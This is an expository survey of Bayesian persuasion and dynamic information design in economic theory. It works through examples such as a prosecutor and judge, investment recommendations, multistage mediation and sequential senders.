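# Sequential Bayesian persuasion and dynamic information design

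## Persuasion with a single message, and what time adds

Information design is the branch of economic theory that studies how one party, the sender, can influence another, the receiver, through information alone. The sender decides what the receiver will be able to find out about some unknown fact, and the receiver then does what is best for her given what she has learned. The sender cannot pay her, threaten her or lie to her. Economists also call the subject Bayesian persuasion, because the receiver revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, knowing who designed the evidence and why. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) opens with the examples of a school that helps its students find jobs by giving only coarse grades and a traffic service that reduces congestion by giving drivers noisy reports.

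Most of this literature grew out of the model in Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), in which the sender speaks once. Later papers let information arrive over time. A sender may release it in instalments, withhold it until the receiver has done some work, or compete with other senders who speak before and after him. "Dynamic information design" is the usual name for this work, and "sequential persuasion" for the part where several signals or senders follow one another. Sometimes the extra freedom does not help the sender, and the best policy is a single announcement, immediate disclosure or silence. In other problems the sender does strictly better by spreading information out. The single-message model is needed to understand what separates the two kinds of problem.

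### The prosecutor and the judge

A judge must convict or acquit a defendant. The defendant's guilt or innocence is the state, the unknown fact that matters for payoffs. The judge and the prosecutor both assign guilt a prior probability of 0.3. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts when her probability of guilt is 0.5 or more. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the sender, here the prosecutor, prefers. The prosecutor gets 1 from a conviction and 0 from an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

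The prosecutor designs an investigation by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. Formally, he chooses a signal, a rule that gives the probability that the judge sees each message in each state. The law requires him to report the outcome honestly.

An investigation that reveals nothing leaves the judge at 0.3, and she acquits everybody. One that reveals everything convicts the guilty 30% and no one else. The best signal does twice as well. It yields the message "guilty" for every guilty defendant and also, with probability 3/7, for an innocent one; the remaining 4/7 of the innocent get the message "innocent". Out of 100 defendants:

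| | message "guilty" | message "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |
| judge's probability of guilt | 0.5 | 0 |
| verdict | convict | acquit |

The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent, yet she convicts 60% of all defendants. Her beliefs are correct. After the message "guilty", the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so conviction is as good a verdict as acquittal. But she gains nothing from the investigation, because she gives the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without it. Full disclosure would have let her judge all 100 correctly.

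The prosecutor can do no better, for two reasons. If some guilty defendants drew the message "innocent", moving them to "guilty" would bring more convictions and make that message more convincing. If the message "guilty" left the judge above 0.5, he could mix in a few more innocent defendants and she would still convict. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove general versions of both points. Under an optimal signal, a receiver who takes the action the sender likes least is certain that it is right for her. If the signal leaves her uncertain and she has finitely many actions, she is indifferent between two of them, except in knife-edge cases.

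### Splitting a belief

A signal affects the judge only through the belief it leaves her with. Seen from the start, that belief is a lottery, here 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, and its average is the prior: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Game theorists call this splitting the prior. Bayes' rule forces the average of the posteriors, the beliefs after the message, to equal the prior, and it imposes nothing else. For any lottery over beliefs with the right average, some signal produces it. Writing μ₀ for the prior, μₛ for the posterior after message s and τ(μₛ) for the chance of that posterior, the signal is

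π(s | state) = μₛ(state) × τ(μₛ) / μ₀(state).

For the message "guilty", this gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 when the defendant is guilty and 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 when he is innocent, as above.

The sender can therefore search over splits of the prior instead of over tests and witnesses. Let v̂(μ) be his expected payoff when the receiver holds belief μ and acts on it. For the prosecutor, v̂ is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from there on. If the sender splits the prior between two beliefs, his expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the line segment joining the corresponding points on the graph of v̂. The highest payoff he can reach at each prior is given by the smallest concave function that lies nowhere below v̂. This function is called the concavification of v̂, written V, and the sender gains from persuasion exactly when V(μ₀) exceeds v̂(μ₀). In the courtroom example, V(μ) = 2μ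 up to 0.5 and 1 afterwards, so V(0.3) = 0.6.

Revealing nothing is optimal if v̂ is concave, and revealing everything is optimal if it is convex. Kamenica and Gentzkow's example is a lobby that funds a study to influence a politician. The politician wants to set a policy a equal to the socially best one, ω, which lies between 0 and 1. The lobby wants the policy to be αω + (1 − α)ω*, a blend of the best policy and a fixed target ω* above 1. Both sides lose the square of the distance from what they want. Leaving out terms whose average no signal can change, the lobby's payoff is (2α − 1) times the square of the politician's expected ω. The lobby should therefore commission a fully revealing study if α is above 1/2 and no study if α is below 1/2, however extreme its target ω* is. A slanted study is never strictly best in this model, yet industry-funded research often looks slanted. Kamenica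 and Gentzkow suggest that the audience may not be fully rational, that the lobby may be unable to commit to leaving the results alone, or that the payoffs may be different.

One can draw the graph only with two or three possible states. With more states, concavification still yields qualitative facts about the best signal, but, as Kamenica notes, it does not directly give the signal.

### Recommendations and obedience

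Another approach works with actions instead of beliefs. Suppose an investigation can produce ten messages, six of which lead the judge to convict. The prosecutor loses nothing by merging those six into one message, "convict". Convicting was best for the judge after each of the six, so it is still best when she knows only that one of them occurred. The sender can therefore restrict himself to recommending actions, subject to obedience, which means that the receiver must want to follow each recommendation given what it reveals.

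In the judge example, let g be the chance that the prosecutor recommends conviction when the defendant is guilty, and n the chance when he is innocent. The judge obeys "convict" if 0.3g ≥ 0.7n. She must also be willing to obey "acquit", which is easy to satisfy at this prior. The prosecutor wants 0.3g + 0.7n as large as possible, so he sets g = 1 and n = 3/7. The objective and the constraints are linear in g and n, so this is a linear program, which computers solve well.

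Bergemann and Morris (2019) base their survey, *Information Design*, on this formulation. In their leading example, a government wants a firm to invest. Good and bad conditions are equally likely, and investing pays the firm 0.55 in good conditions and −1 in bad ones, so without information it does not invest. For the firm to obey a recommendation to invest, the chance of that recommendation in bad conditions must be at most 0.55 times the chance in good ones. The government's best rule always recommends investment in good conditions and recommends it 55% of the time in bad ones, so the firm invests with probability 0.775.

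In the same example, the receiver's own knowledge can limit the sender's influence. Suppose the firm has a private signal about conditions that is correct with probability q. At q = 0.6 the government can achieve the same outcomes as when the firm knew nothing, because a signal that weak would not change the firm's decision by itself. At higher q the set of achievable outcomes shrinks, and at q = 1 the government has no influence. With several players, the outcomes that satisfy every player's obedience constraints are what Bergemann and Morris call Bayes correlated equilibria.

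### What commitment means

Everything so far depends on the judge trusting that "guilty" comes up for only 3/7 of the innocent. If the prosecutor could look at the result and then say anything he liked, he would always say "guilty", and she would ignore him. Kamenica and Gentzkow avoid this problem by assuming that the sender fixes the signal in advance, the receiver sees which signal he fixed, and the message reaches her undistorted. They call the assumption strong but argue that it is weaker than it looks.

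Institutions partly justify the assumption that the sender can commit. In *Brady v. Maryland* the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused, and a prosecutor who wants convictions will volunteer the rest. Schools publish grading policies, and medical researchers register clinical trials before enrolling patients. Theory also supports the assumption. If the prosecutor designs the investigation in public, sees the result in private, and can withhold any of it but report only what is verifiable, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as if he had to disclose everything. Where no form of commitment exists, the model still gives an upper bound on what the sender can gain from any form of communication. In *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, Best and Quigley (2016) study whether a reputation can replace commitment when one sender faces a stream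 of short-lived receivers. In their model it does so fully only if the best committed strategy is what they call "honest".

With more than one date, commitment can mean two things. A sender with within-period commitment can commit to today's signal but not tomorrow's. A sender with full commitment can commit to his whole future policy, including what he will reveal after each action the receiver might take. The two coincide in the single-message model and in many problems that look dynamic.

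### Why many messages can collapse into one

Suppose the prosecutor runs several investigations in sequence, choosing each based on the earlier results, and the judge rules once, at the end. Each investigation may change her belief, but the average of her possible new beliefs equals her current one. Her possible final beliefs therefore average to the prior of 0.3, and a single signal can produce the same distribution of final beliefs. Because her verdict depends only on her final belief, that signal gives both parties the same payoffs as the sequence, so no sequence can raise the probability of conviction above 60%.

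For example, suppose a first test moves the judge's belief from 0.3 to 0.5 or 0.1 with equal probability. If it reaches 0.5, the prosecutor stops. If it falls to 0.1, he orders a second test, which raises it to 0.5 with probability 1/5 and otherwise lowers it to 0. The total chance of conviction is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. In this problem, he also doesn't need to promise to stop, because more evidence at 0.5 can only lower the chance of conviction, and at 0 there is nothing left to discover. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender never needs to promise to stop after an optimal signal. If he could gain by splitting one of the final beliefs again, he could have included that split in the original signal, so the signal would not have been optimal.

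The concavification method comes from the study of infinitely repeated games. Between 1966 and 1968 Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and other theorists worked for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which worried that American conduct in successive arms talks might reveal something about the American arsenal to the Russians. Aumann and Maschler modelled two players who repeat one of two zero-sum games forever. Only one player knows which game it is, and the other sees moves but not payoffs. Both are infinitely patient and care only about their long-run average payoff, so the informed player's opening moves matter only as signals. Choosing how much to reveal through them is therefore the same problem the prosecutor faces, even though the game is repeated. According to Kamenica, the technique was then used only in the study of repeated games for about half a century. Renault (2018),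 in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, presents the original model, and Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, traces the connection from it to persuasion and to cheap talk, where the sender may lie.

### When the reduction fails

Kamenica states the reduction for settings where the state and the set of available actions do not change and the players are patient enough that the date of the action is irrelevant. The proof also assumes a single sender who can choose any signal and a single Bayesian receiver who acts once. If any of these assumptions fails, time can matter, though for different reasons.

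- The state changes. Beliefs then move even when nobody says anything. An employee who starts out unready for promotion and becomes ready at some random moment grows more confident under silence, so a firm that wants her to stay patient cannot just keep quiet.
- The receiver chooses repeatedly. Repetition alone is not enough. Take a fixed state, the same decision every day, and a receiver who looks only at today's payoff and learns nothing from her own past choices. On no day can the sender's average payoff exceed V at the prior, and he gets that much every day by sending the best single signal on the first day and then falling silent. Things change when she is forward-looking, since the sender can then, as Bergemann and Morris put it, use information "as an incentive device to reward behavior over time". They change too when her earlier choices alter what she can do later.
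- The receiver decides when to act, and waiting costs her something. The judge gets 70 verdicts in 100 right whether or not she listens to the prosecutor, so any cost of listening, however small, would lead her to acquit at once. A prosecutor who can bind himself need only make his evidence slightly more informative. One who cannot may face a judge who expects nothing worth waiting for. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2023), whose work *Persuading while Learning* (2024) summarises, study a model where information is costly both to produce and to absorb, and find that equilibrium play can come close to Kamenica and Gentzkow's best outcome as the costs vanish.
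- Evidence arrives slowly. The receiver's belief then passes through intermediate values, and at each of them somebody can decide to stop.
- The sender can use only certain signals. Kamenica, Kim and Zapechelnyuk (2021), in *Bayesian persuasion and information design*, mention a prosecutor who has several forensic tests available and cannot design a new one. A sequence of such tests may reach splits that no one of them reaches.
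- Several senders speak. A defence lawyer who follows the prosecutor would not leave the judge at 0.5. He would look for evidence that nearly always lowers her belief by a hair and, rarely, raises it a great deal, and so turn most of those convictions into acquittals.
- Several receivers act. If they care about one another's actions and the sender can write to them privately, a receiver's belief about the state no longer determines what she does. A bidder at an auction behaves differently when she thinks her rivals are well informed. Over time they can also learn by watching each other.
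- The receiver does not update by Bayes' rule, in which case two weak messages may leave her with a different belief from one strong message of the same content.

Restricted signals and slow evidence often go together, and the courtroom example shows how much they can hurt the sender. Brocas and Carrillo, in a 2007 paper that Kamenica and Gentzkow name among their closest predecessors, let the sender choose only how many results of one fixed two-outcome test to generate. Suppose the prosecutor's only test is right 70% of the time, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, and he must publish every result. One positive result raises the judge's belief in guilt from 0.3 to exactly 0.5, and it occurs with probability 0.42. If he may run up to three tests and stop as soon as her belief reaches 0.5, the chance of conviction rises to about 0.51, because he also wins when one negative result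 is followed by two positives. With no limit on the number of tests it rises to 0.6, because her belief either reaches 0.5 at some point or sinks towards 0, and its average has to stay at 0.3. Unlimited testing therefore makes up entirely for the crude test in this example, but it would not if there were a deadline or a fee for each test.

### What the surveys cover

*Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) is the only one of the main surveys about dynamics. It starts from 1999 work on strategic experimentation, in which several players try a risky option of unknown value and learn from each other's results. It then covers senders who disclose information to motivate someone else to experiment, delegation over time, and fully informed senders who influence a receiver's actions more generally. It leaves out monetary payments and, with few exceptions,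 problems with a single decision maker. Several of the standard models appeared in journals only in 2020, including Ely and Szydlowski's on effort and Orlov and colleagues' on stopping.

The two surveys of 2019 cover dynamic persuasion only briefly. Kamenica gives it one short section, mostly on changing states and on using information to keep an employee working. He mentions senders without full commitment in a footnote and says he lacked space for the rest. Bergemann and Morris assume a static setting and spend one paragraph on the dynamic papers, referring readers to Hörner and Skrzypacz. Two years later, Kamenica and colleagues still listed persuasion within a continuing relationship as a promising research direction.

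More recent overviews have not filled the gap. The subsection on information design in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) covers only static theory, namely the concavification formula, Bayes correlated equilibrium and the sale of information. The literature review in *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024) is a better guide to models in which the receiver decides when to stop. That paper's general framework includes the single-message theory as the limiting case in which nothing depends on the date.

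## Several players who move in stages

When a sender informs several players, each cares about the state and what the others will do, and the sender can influence their beliefs about both. This is easier to analyze with recommendations than with splitting.

Suppose the government in the earlier investment example faces two firms instead of one. Investing earns each firm 0.55 in good conditions and −1 in bad ones, which are equally likely, plus 0.1 if both invest. The government recommends that both invest whenever conditions are good, and with probability p when conditions are bad. A firm that expects the other to follow the recommendation will follow it too if 0.65 − 0.9p ≥ 0, so the government can set p as high as about 0.72, compared with 0.55 when there is only one firm.

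Suppose instead that the firms are rivals and each loses 0.1 when both invest. Joint recommendations then reach only p = 0.41, and the government does better by writing to each firm privately. In bad conditions it recommends investment to at most one firm, and each firm can get the recommendation with probability 0.45. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, describe the same pattern, in which public messages work best when players want to match each other and private ones when they want to differ.

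### Obedience with several players

Let P(t, θ) be the probability that the state is θ and that the players already know t, where t lists what each of them knows. A recommendation rule σ(a | t, θ) gives the chance of recommending the actions a, one to each player. The rule is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if every player i is willing to obey, whatever she knows, whatever action aᵢ she hears and whatever other action aᵢ′ she considers:

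Σ P(t, θ) σ(a | t, θ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0.

Here uᵢ is her payoff and a₋ᵢ denotes the other players' actions. The sum runs over everything she does not know, namely the state and the other players' information and recommendations.

Bergemann and Morris's theorem is that these rules yield exactly the outcomes that can arise when the players get extra information of any kind and then play a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, in which each player's plan is best for her given the others' plans. If each player's extra information is her recommendation, the inequality makes following the recommendations an equilibrium, which proves half of the theorem. The other half starts from any extra information and any equilibrium, and merges all the messages that lead a player to the same action into one recommendation, as the prosecutor could with his messages to the judge. Like the judge, she obeys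 because the action was best for her after each of the merged messages.

The theorem can be used literally to find the best rule that a real sender, such as the government, can get players to obey. In their 2019 survey, Bergemann and Morris put more weight on what they call the metaphorical use, which involves no actual sender. For example, an analyst may know the rules of an auction but not what the bidders know about the goods or about each other. The analyst can solve the same inequalities to find every outcome that some pattern of information could explain.

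The definition lets the rule depend on what the players already know, as if the sender could see it. An analyst who wants to cover every possibility needs this. But a real sender might have to ask the players what they know, and would then have to stop them from lying, and from lying and disobeying together. In Bergemann and Morris's example of a bank depositor with some private knowledge, these extra conditions make the set of achievable outcomes strictly smaller.

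### Why one round of recommendations is not enough

When players move in stages, they can also learn about each other's past moves. Makris and Renou (2023), in *Information design in multistage games*, show how much this matters using a game with no other uncertainty. Player 1 chooses T or B, then player 2 chooses L or R without seeing player 1's choice. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

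| | player 2 chooses L | player 2 chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| player 1 chooses T | 2, 2 | below 1, 1 |
| player 1 chooses B | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the sender wants player 1 to earn as much as possible. If we write the game in strategic form, as a table of complete plans, and apply the static definition to it, the only possible payoffs are (1, 1). The mediator, the imaginary figure who makes the recommendations, then speaks to both players only before the game. Player 2's choice cannot respond to player 1's, so player 1 does better with B whatever player 2 does and will not obey a recommendation to play T. Player 2 knows this and plays R.

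Showing player 2 what player 1 did already improves on that. She plays L after T, which gives her 2 instead of 1, and R after B, which gives her 1 instead of 0. Player 1 therefore gets 2 from T and 1 from B, and plays T, so the payoffs are (2, 2).

Player 1 can do better still if player 2 learns less. The mediator tosses a fair coin and privately recommends T or B to player 1, then recommends L to player 2 if player 1 obeyed and R if he did not. When player 2 hears L, she knows that player 1 obeyed but not which action he took. L gives her 2 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 1, and R gives her 1 for certain, so she is willing to play L. Player 1 is also willing to obey. If he hears B, obeying gives him 3, his highest payoff. If he hears T, switching to B would lead player 2 to play R and reduce his payoff from 2 to 1. The average payoffs are (5/2, 1).

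This is the most player 1 can get. If the mediator recommends T with probability q, player 1's average payoff is 3 − q, and player 2 accepts L only if 2q ≥ 1. The best choice is therefore q = 1/2, which leaves her indifferent, just as the prosecutor's best investigation leaves the judge indifferent. No other scheme does better. Player 2 can always secure 1 by playing R, and any mixture of the four outcomes that gives her at least 1 gives player 1 at most 5/2.

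Reversing the order of moves leaves the table of complete plans unchanged but removes all of these gains. If player 2 moves first, her action cannot depend on player 1's, and (1, 1) is again the only possible result. The table therefore omits the order of moves, which the sender can use. Makris and Renou also identify the games in which a single initial round of recommendations covering complete plans is enough. In these games, chance settles all states and all the players' own information at the outset, even if the players learn it gradually, and everyone sees every past action.

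### Recommendations at every history

In the general model there are finitely many stages. At each one a state may arise that depends on earlier states and actions, the players learn something and then they act. Makris and Renou call this the base game. An expansion of it is the same game with extra messages, which at each stage may depend on everything that has happened so far. In their version of Bayes correlated equilibrium the mediator knows all of that too, and makes a private recommendation to each player at every stage. Obedience means that, for each player i and every plan τᵢ for disobeying at some point,

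E[uᵢ | everyone obeys] ≥ E[uᵢ | player i follows τᵢ and the others obey].

The plan τᵢ may be complex, such as obeying twice, disobeying once and then choosing later moves based on what happens next. Makris and Renou's main theorem is that the outcomes of these equilibria are exactly the outcomes of all Bayes–Nash equilibria of all expansions. They stress that the all-knowing mediator is "a metaphor, an abstract entity" that stands for whatever source of information the players have.

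The proof relies on work from 1986 by Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges on games in stages with a mediator who knows only what the players report. Their revelation principle holds that the mediator loses nothing by using the simplest arrangement, in which players report honestly and hear only recommended actions. *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) explains why by giving each player an imaginary assistant who takes her report, deals with the mediator through whatever complicated system is in place, and tells her what to do. The player has no reason to mislead an assistant who is carrying out her own best plan. The assistants and the mediator can then be treated as a single mediator, to whom the players report honestly and whom they obey.

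Makris and Renou add a dummy player to such a game. The dummy sees everything, has no stake in the outcome and reports what it sees to the mediator, who can then send whatever messages the expansion specifies. By the revelation principle, recommendations can replace those messages. The argument relies only on a revelation principle, so it also applies to any other equilibrium concept that has one.

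The theorem does require that extra messages only provide information, as a game with one player shows. She chooses action 0 or action 1 and wins if the state that arises afterwards is favourable, which has probability 1/2 after action 0 and 1/6 after action 1. Her best choice is action 0, so she wins half the time. Suppose instead that she first receives one of two equally likely tips. After the good tip, she is certain to win with action 0 and lose with action 1. After the bad tip, she is certain to lose with action 0 but wins with probability 1/3 with action 1. Each action still has the same average chance of winning, but by following the tips she wins two times in three. No mediator can reproduce this, even one who knows everything that has happened, because the tip helps to determine a state that does not exist yet. This problem does not arise in a static game, where any extra message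 that leaves the average probabilities unchanged can be treated as information about a state that already exists.

The theorem can change an analyst's judgement of whether someone's behaviour is rational. Suppose a person chooses among left, centre and right on two occasions. Left always pays 0, centre pays 1 in one state and right pays 1 in the other, and the state stays the same. She picks left and then centre. De Oliveira and Lamba assumed in earlier work that her information arrives whatever she does. Under that assumption, no information can explain her first choice, because tossing a coin between centre and right would have earned her 1/2 on average. Makris and Renou allow her information to depend on her actions, so she might learn the state only if she starts with left. If the states are equally likely, left followed by the correct choice gives her 1 in total, the same as her expected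 total from guessing twice, so her behaviour is rational.

### Rational behaviour after a surprise

A known weakness of Bayes–Nash equilibrium in games with stages is that it allows a player to plan something foolish at a point she never expects to reach. Makris and Renou study a seller who names a price and a buyer who accepts or refuses it. Suppose the object is worth 10 or 30 to the buyer with equal probability, and at first neither of them knows which. The buyer could plan to refuse every price above 1, and a seller who expected this would ask for 1. Refusing a price of 5 would be absurd for a buyer who knows that the object is worth at least 10, but the equilibrium allows this plan because the seller never asks for more than 1.

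If the buyer has to act rationally whatever the seller asks, the seller can always get a price just under 10. Makris and Renou show that any division is possible in which the seller gets at least that much, the buyer does not lose and the total is at most the average value of 20. The extremes are that the seller learns the value and charges exactly that, earning 20 on average, or that the seller asks for just under 10 and the buyer gains about 10. In the second case, the seller does not ask for 15 because the buyer would refuse. An unexpected price has prior probability zero, so Bayes' rule does not determine what the buyer should infer from it, and the buyer may conclude that the object is worth 10.

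Myerson calls an action like refusing 5 codominated. No belief that fits the player's own information can justify it, even if she expects nobody to take a codominated action later. Sugaya and Wolitzky ask which outcomes a mediator can achieve in sequential equilibrium, a standard concept that requires players to choose rationally in every situation and to form beliefs after a surprise as if everyone occasionally made mistakes. They show that these are the outcomes of ordinary Nash equilibria with honest reports and direct recommendations, once the codominated actions are deleted. The remaining conditions are linear inequalities, so an algorithm can find the mediator's best rule.

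They also find that the revelation principle fails for sequential equilibrium. In their example, player 1 chooses A, B or C, and then the mediator chooses A or B. Player 1 gains 1 if his choice differs from the mediator's, loses 1 if player 2 punishes him, and loses 3 if he chose C. After choosing, he privately sees the result of a coin toss, n or p. Player 2 sees only whether the two choices differ, and she loses 1 by punishing unless player 1 chose C and the coin showed p. The mediator wants to recommend A or B at random, have player 1 obey, and then match his choice.

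To deter player 1 from disobeying, player 2 must be ready to punish a mismatch, but she punishes only if she is sure that he chose C and the coin showed p. The mediator can learn the coin toss only from player 1. If he had chosen C by mistake, he would report whichever result made punishment less likely, so the mediator cannot recommend punishment more often after p than after n. Player 2 can therefore be at most half sure that he chose C and the coin showed p, so she does not punish.

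The problem is solved if the mediator can send player 1 one extra message, a "free pass" promising that his later reports will almost certainly have no effect. Once he receives it, he has no reason to lie. The mediator never sends the pass in equilibrium, but player 2 can now attribute a recommendation to punish to a series of mistakes in which the mediator sent the pass, player 1 chose C and honestly reported p, and the mediator acted on the report. With that belief, she is willing to punish.

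The failure affects how outcomes are achieved more than which outcomes are possible. Sugaya and Wolitzky consider a more permissive concept, conditional probability perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which a single system of beliefs covers every event, including those of probability zero. It allows the same outcomes as sequential equilibrium, and recommendations alone are enough to achieve them. Makris and Renou use it for the bargaining problem. With a single receiver, neither concept is needed, because every Nash equilibrium outcome is also a sequential equilibrium outcome with plain recommendations. The same is true if each player acts only once and cares only about the state and her own action. The difficulties arise when several players hold private information and take actions that affect each other.

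### When the order of moves is open

Makris and Renou take the order of moves as given. That suits a central bank's weekly auctions, whose format is public, but it suits other cases less well. *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games* (Makris and Renou, 2021), an earlier version of the same paper, mentions the Brexit negotiations, where it was hard to say what game the two sides were playing. Doval and Ely (*Sequential Information Design*, 2020) assume that an analyst knows only the players, their actions, the states and the payoffs. They characterise every outcome that some order of moves, combined with some information, could produce, and call their concept coordinated equilibrium.

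The prisoner's dilemma shows how much the order of moves can add. Two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 5 each, and if both defect they get 0. A player who defects alone gets 10, and the other loses 10. Neither cooperates if they move at the same time, and they don't cooperate in a known order either, because the player who moves last always gains by defecting.

Now suppose a fair coin decides who moves first and neither player learns the result. The mediator recommends cooperation to the first player, and recommends it to the second only if the first cooperated. A player who hears "cooperate" is equally likely to be first or second. If she is first and defects, the other player will hear "defect", and she gets 0 instead of 5. If she is second and defects, she gets 10 instead of 5. The possible loss equals the possible gain, so she is willing to cooperate, and both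 players get 5. With these payoffs only a fair coin works, because a biased coin would make one player more likely to be second, and she would defect. If a lone defector got more than 10, no coin would work.

Doval and Ely's characterisation covers only games they call admissible, which must meet three conditions. *Supplement to "Sequential Information Design"* (Doval and Ely, 2020) gives an example for each condition to show that dropping it would allow outcomes that recommendations cannot reproduce.

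- No delegation: a player cannot leave her own action for somebody else to settle. If one prisoner could choose "whatever the other one does", the other would be deciding for both and would compare 5 with 0. They would cooperate however tempting it was to defect alone.
- Know your action: a player who makes a final choice knows which action she has chosen. Doval and Ely describe a game in which player 1 does better with A than with B whatever the others do. Yet he prefers a move that gives him A or B without his knowing which, because the others would take advantage of an open choice of A. He would never obey a recommendation to play B.
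- No partial commitments: a player cannot rule out some of her actions before making her choice. Suppose player 1 can take a safe payoff of 2, or play on for a result that pays him 5 or 1. If he can give up the safe option first, and a fair coin then picks the result, he expects 3 and gives it up. But if he still has the safe option when he hears that he is about to get 1, he takes the 2.

Neither model is a special case of the other. Doval and Ely do not fix the order in which players move, while Makris and Renou let players' actions change later states, as when two firms invest in how well they fit together before a merger.

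### When players settle on the wrong equilibrium

These theorems all describe outcomes that occur in at least one equilibrium, but they do not guarantee that the players will choose that equilibrium. In the earlier example, two firms each gain an extra 0.1 if both invest, and the government recommends investment 72% of the time in bad conditions. A firm that hears "invest" expects to break even if the other firm also invests, and to lose 0.1 if it does not. There is therefore a second equilibrium in which both firms ignore the recommendation, and a cautious government has to take it into account.

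Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2020) assume that players always settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the sender, the one with the least investment. To succeed, a rule must then satisfy sequential obedience, a stronger condition than ordinary obedience. The sender puts the players in a random order, and each player must be willing to invest even if she believes that only the players ahead of her will. *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (2026) notes that ordinary obedience relies on the optimistic assumption that players coordinate on the equilibrium the sender prefers. Finding the best rule under sequential obedience is still a linear program.

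Suppose the two firms are equally likely to come in either order. A firm that hears "invest" then expects the extra 0.1 only half the time, which is worth 0.05 on average. It strictly prefers to invest if 0.60 − 0.95p > 0, so p must stay below 0.63 instead of 0.72. Morris and colleagues show that, in a large class of games, the sender should get all the players to take the same action, as the government does here. To do this, it must send the firms different private messages, such as numbers. The lowest numbers occur almost only in good conditions, so a firm that gets one invests whatever the other does. A firm with the next number up knows that the other may well have one of the lowest, so it invests too, and the same reasoning applies to each higher number on the list.

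The government loses the difference between 0.72 and 0.63 because it speaks only once. *Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) shows that a sender who can keep speaking can recover all of it. In the paper's model, a very large number of identical players choose between two actions, and each action becomes more attractive as more players take it. Everyone sees how many players are taking each action, and all information is public. A player can change her action only at random moments, as when a loan comes up for renewal. In at least one state, the sender's preferred action is best for a player whatever the others do.

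Suppose many firms are already investing, and each earns 0.1 times the share of firms that invest, on top of the 0.55 or −1. Investing is worthwhile if the probability of good conditions is above 0.581 when all the others stay, or above 0.645 when they all leave. Between these two values, firms may all stay or all leave. Suppose the current probability is 0.6. The government says nothing as long as firms keep investing. If too many leave, it publishes news that has a 95% chance of raising the probability to 0.601 and a 5% chance of lowering it to 0.581.

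The policy stops a run through a chain of reasoning that starts at a probability of 0.645, above which every firm invests. Just below 0.645, a firm with a chance to leave knows that an exodus would trigger the news, which would almost certainly raise the probability above 0.645 and bring the others back. It therefore expects most firms to be investing over the period for which it is committed, so it stays. At a slightly lower probability, firms can rely in the same way on firms staying at the probabilities just above, and the argument repeats down to 0.581. The government never has to raise the probability to 0.645, and in equilibrium it never publishes anything. Koh and colleagues compare the policy to a put option, a contract that insures its owner against a fall in price. The name also recalls the "Fed put", the belief among investors that the US Federal Reserve will step in if markets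 fall.

The sender wants to keep its promise to act after players misbehave, because the news will probably bring them back, and even bad news leaves a belief at which the sender can still keep everyone on its preferred action. Such promises are often hard to believe in other settings, where carrying them out hurts the person who made them. Within-period commitment therefore achieves as much as full commitment here, except in a few situations where the sender's temptation to deviate can be made as small as one likes but not zero.

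The sender can remain silent only while its preferred action is worthwhile for players who expect everyone to take it. At a probability of 0.5, investing loses money even if all the firms invest, so the government has to speak first. One public announcement can raise the belief to just above 0.581 with a chance of 86%, the same overall chance of investment that the optimistic rule gave for the two firms. After that, the government can stay silent, and its promise of news is enough to get the firms to invest. The result also assumes that players are alike and can see what the others are doing. Koh and colleagues extend it to a finite number of players, where the sender has to release some news in equilibrium, but only with a small probability.

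## Several signals before one decision

In the courtroom example, a prosecutor who works alone gains nothing from running several investigations in a row. That can change if someone with other interests can also produce evidence before the judge rules.

### The prosecutor and the attorney

*Sequential Bayesian Persuasion* (Wu, 2018) adds a defence attorney, who gets 1 from an acquittal and 0 from a conviction. The judge still starts with a 0.3 probability of guilt and convicts above 0.5. The prosecutor chooses an investigation. The attorney sees its design and result, then chooses his own, and the judge rules after seeing both.

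We can solve the game by starting with the attorney. If the prosecutor has left the judge's belief at 0.5 or below, the attorney adds no information and she acquits. She has to acquit at exactly 0.5 here, since the attorney could otherwise move her belief just below it. If she holds a higher belief μ, his best reply is to split it between 0.5 and 1. She then acquits with probability 2 − 2μ, so a prosecutor who leaves her belief at 0.75 wins only half the time.

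The prosecutor therefore gets 0 from any belief μ up to 0.5 and 2μ − 1 from any higher belief. This function is convex, so his best investigation reveals everything. He convicts the guilty 30% of defendants, half as many as he could without the attorney, who has nothing to add. The outcome is the same if the attorney goes first.

Wu extends the result to any two senders whose payoffs always add up to the same total. The last sender's best payoff is a concave function of the belief he inherits, because it is a concavification. The other sender gets the total minus that payoff, which is a convex function of the same belief, so full disclosure is always one of his best choices.

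### Working back through many senders

With more senders, the same steps repeat. We concavify the last sender's payoff and work out how his best splits affect everyone else's payoffs. This gives the next-to-last sender a new payoff function, which we concavify in turn, and so on back to the first sender. Wu calls this recursive concavification.

In *Sequential persuasion*, Li and Norman (2021) replace the graphs with a finite list of beliefs. Each sender sees the earlier experiments and can add any information to them but cannot remove any. They assume finitely many states and actions, so each of the receiver's actions is best for her on a region of beliefs with finitely many corners. No sender needs to leave her belief anywhere except at a corner. In the courtroom example, the corners are 0, 0.5 and 1.

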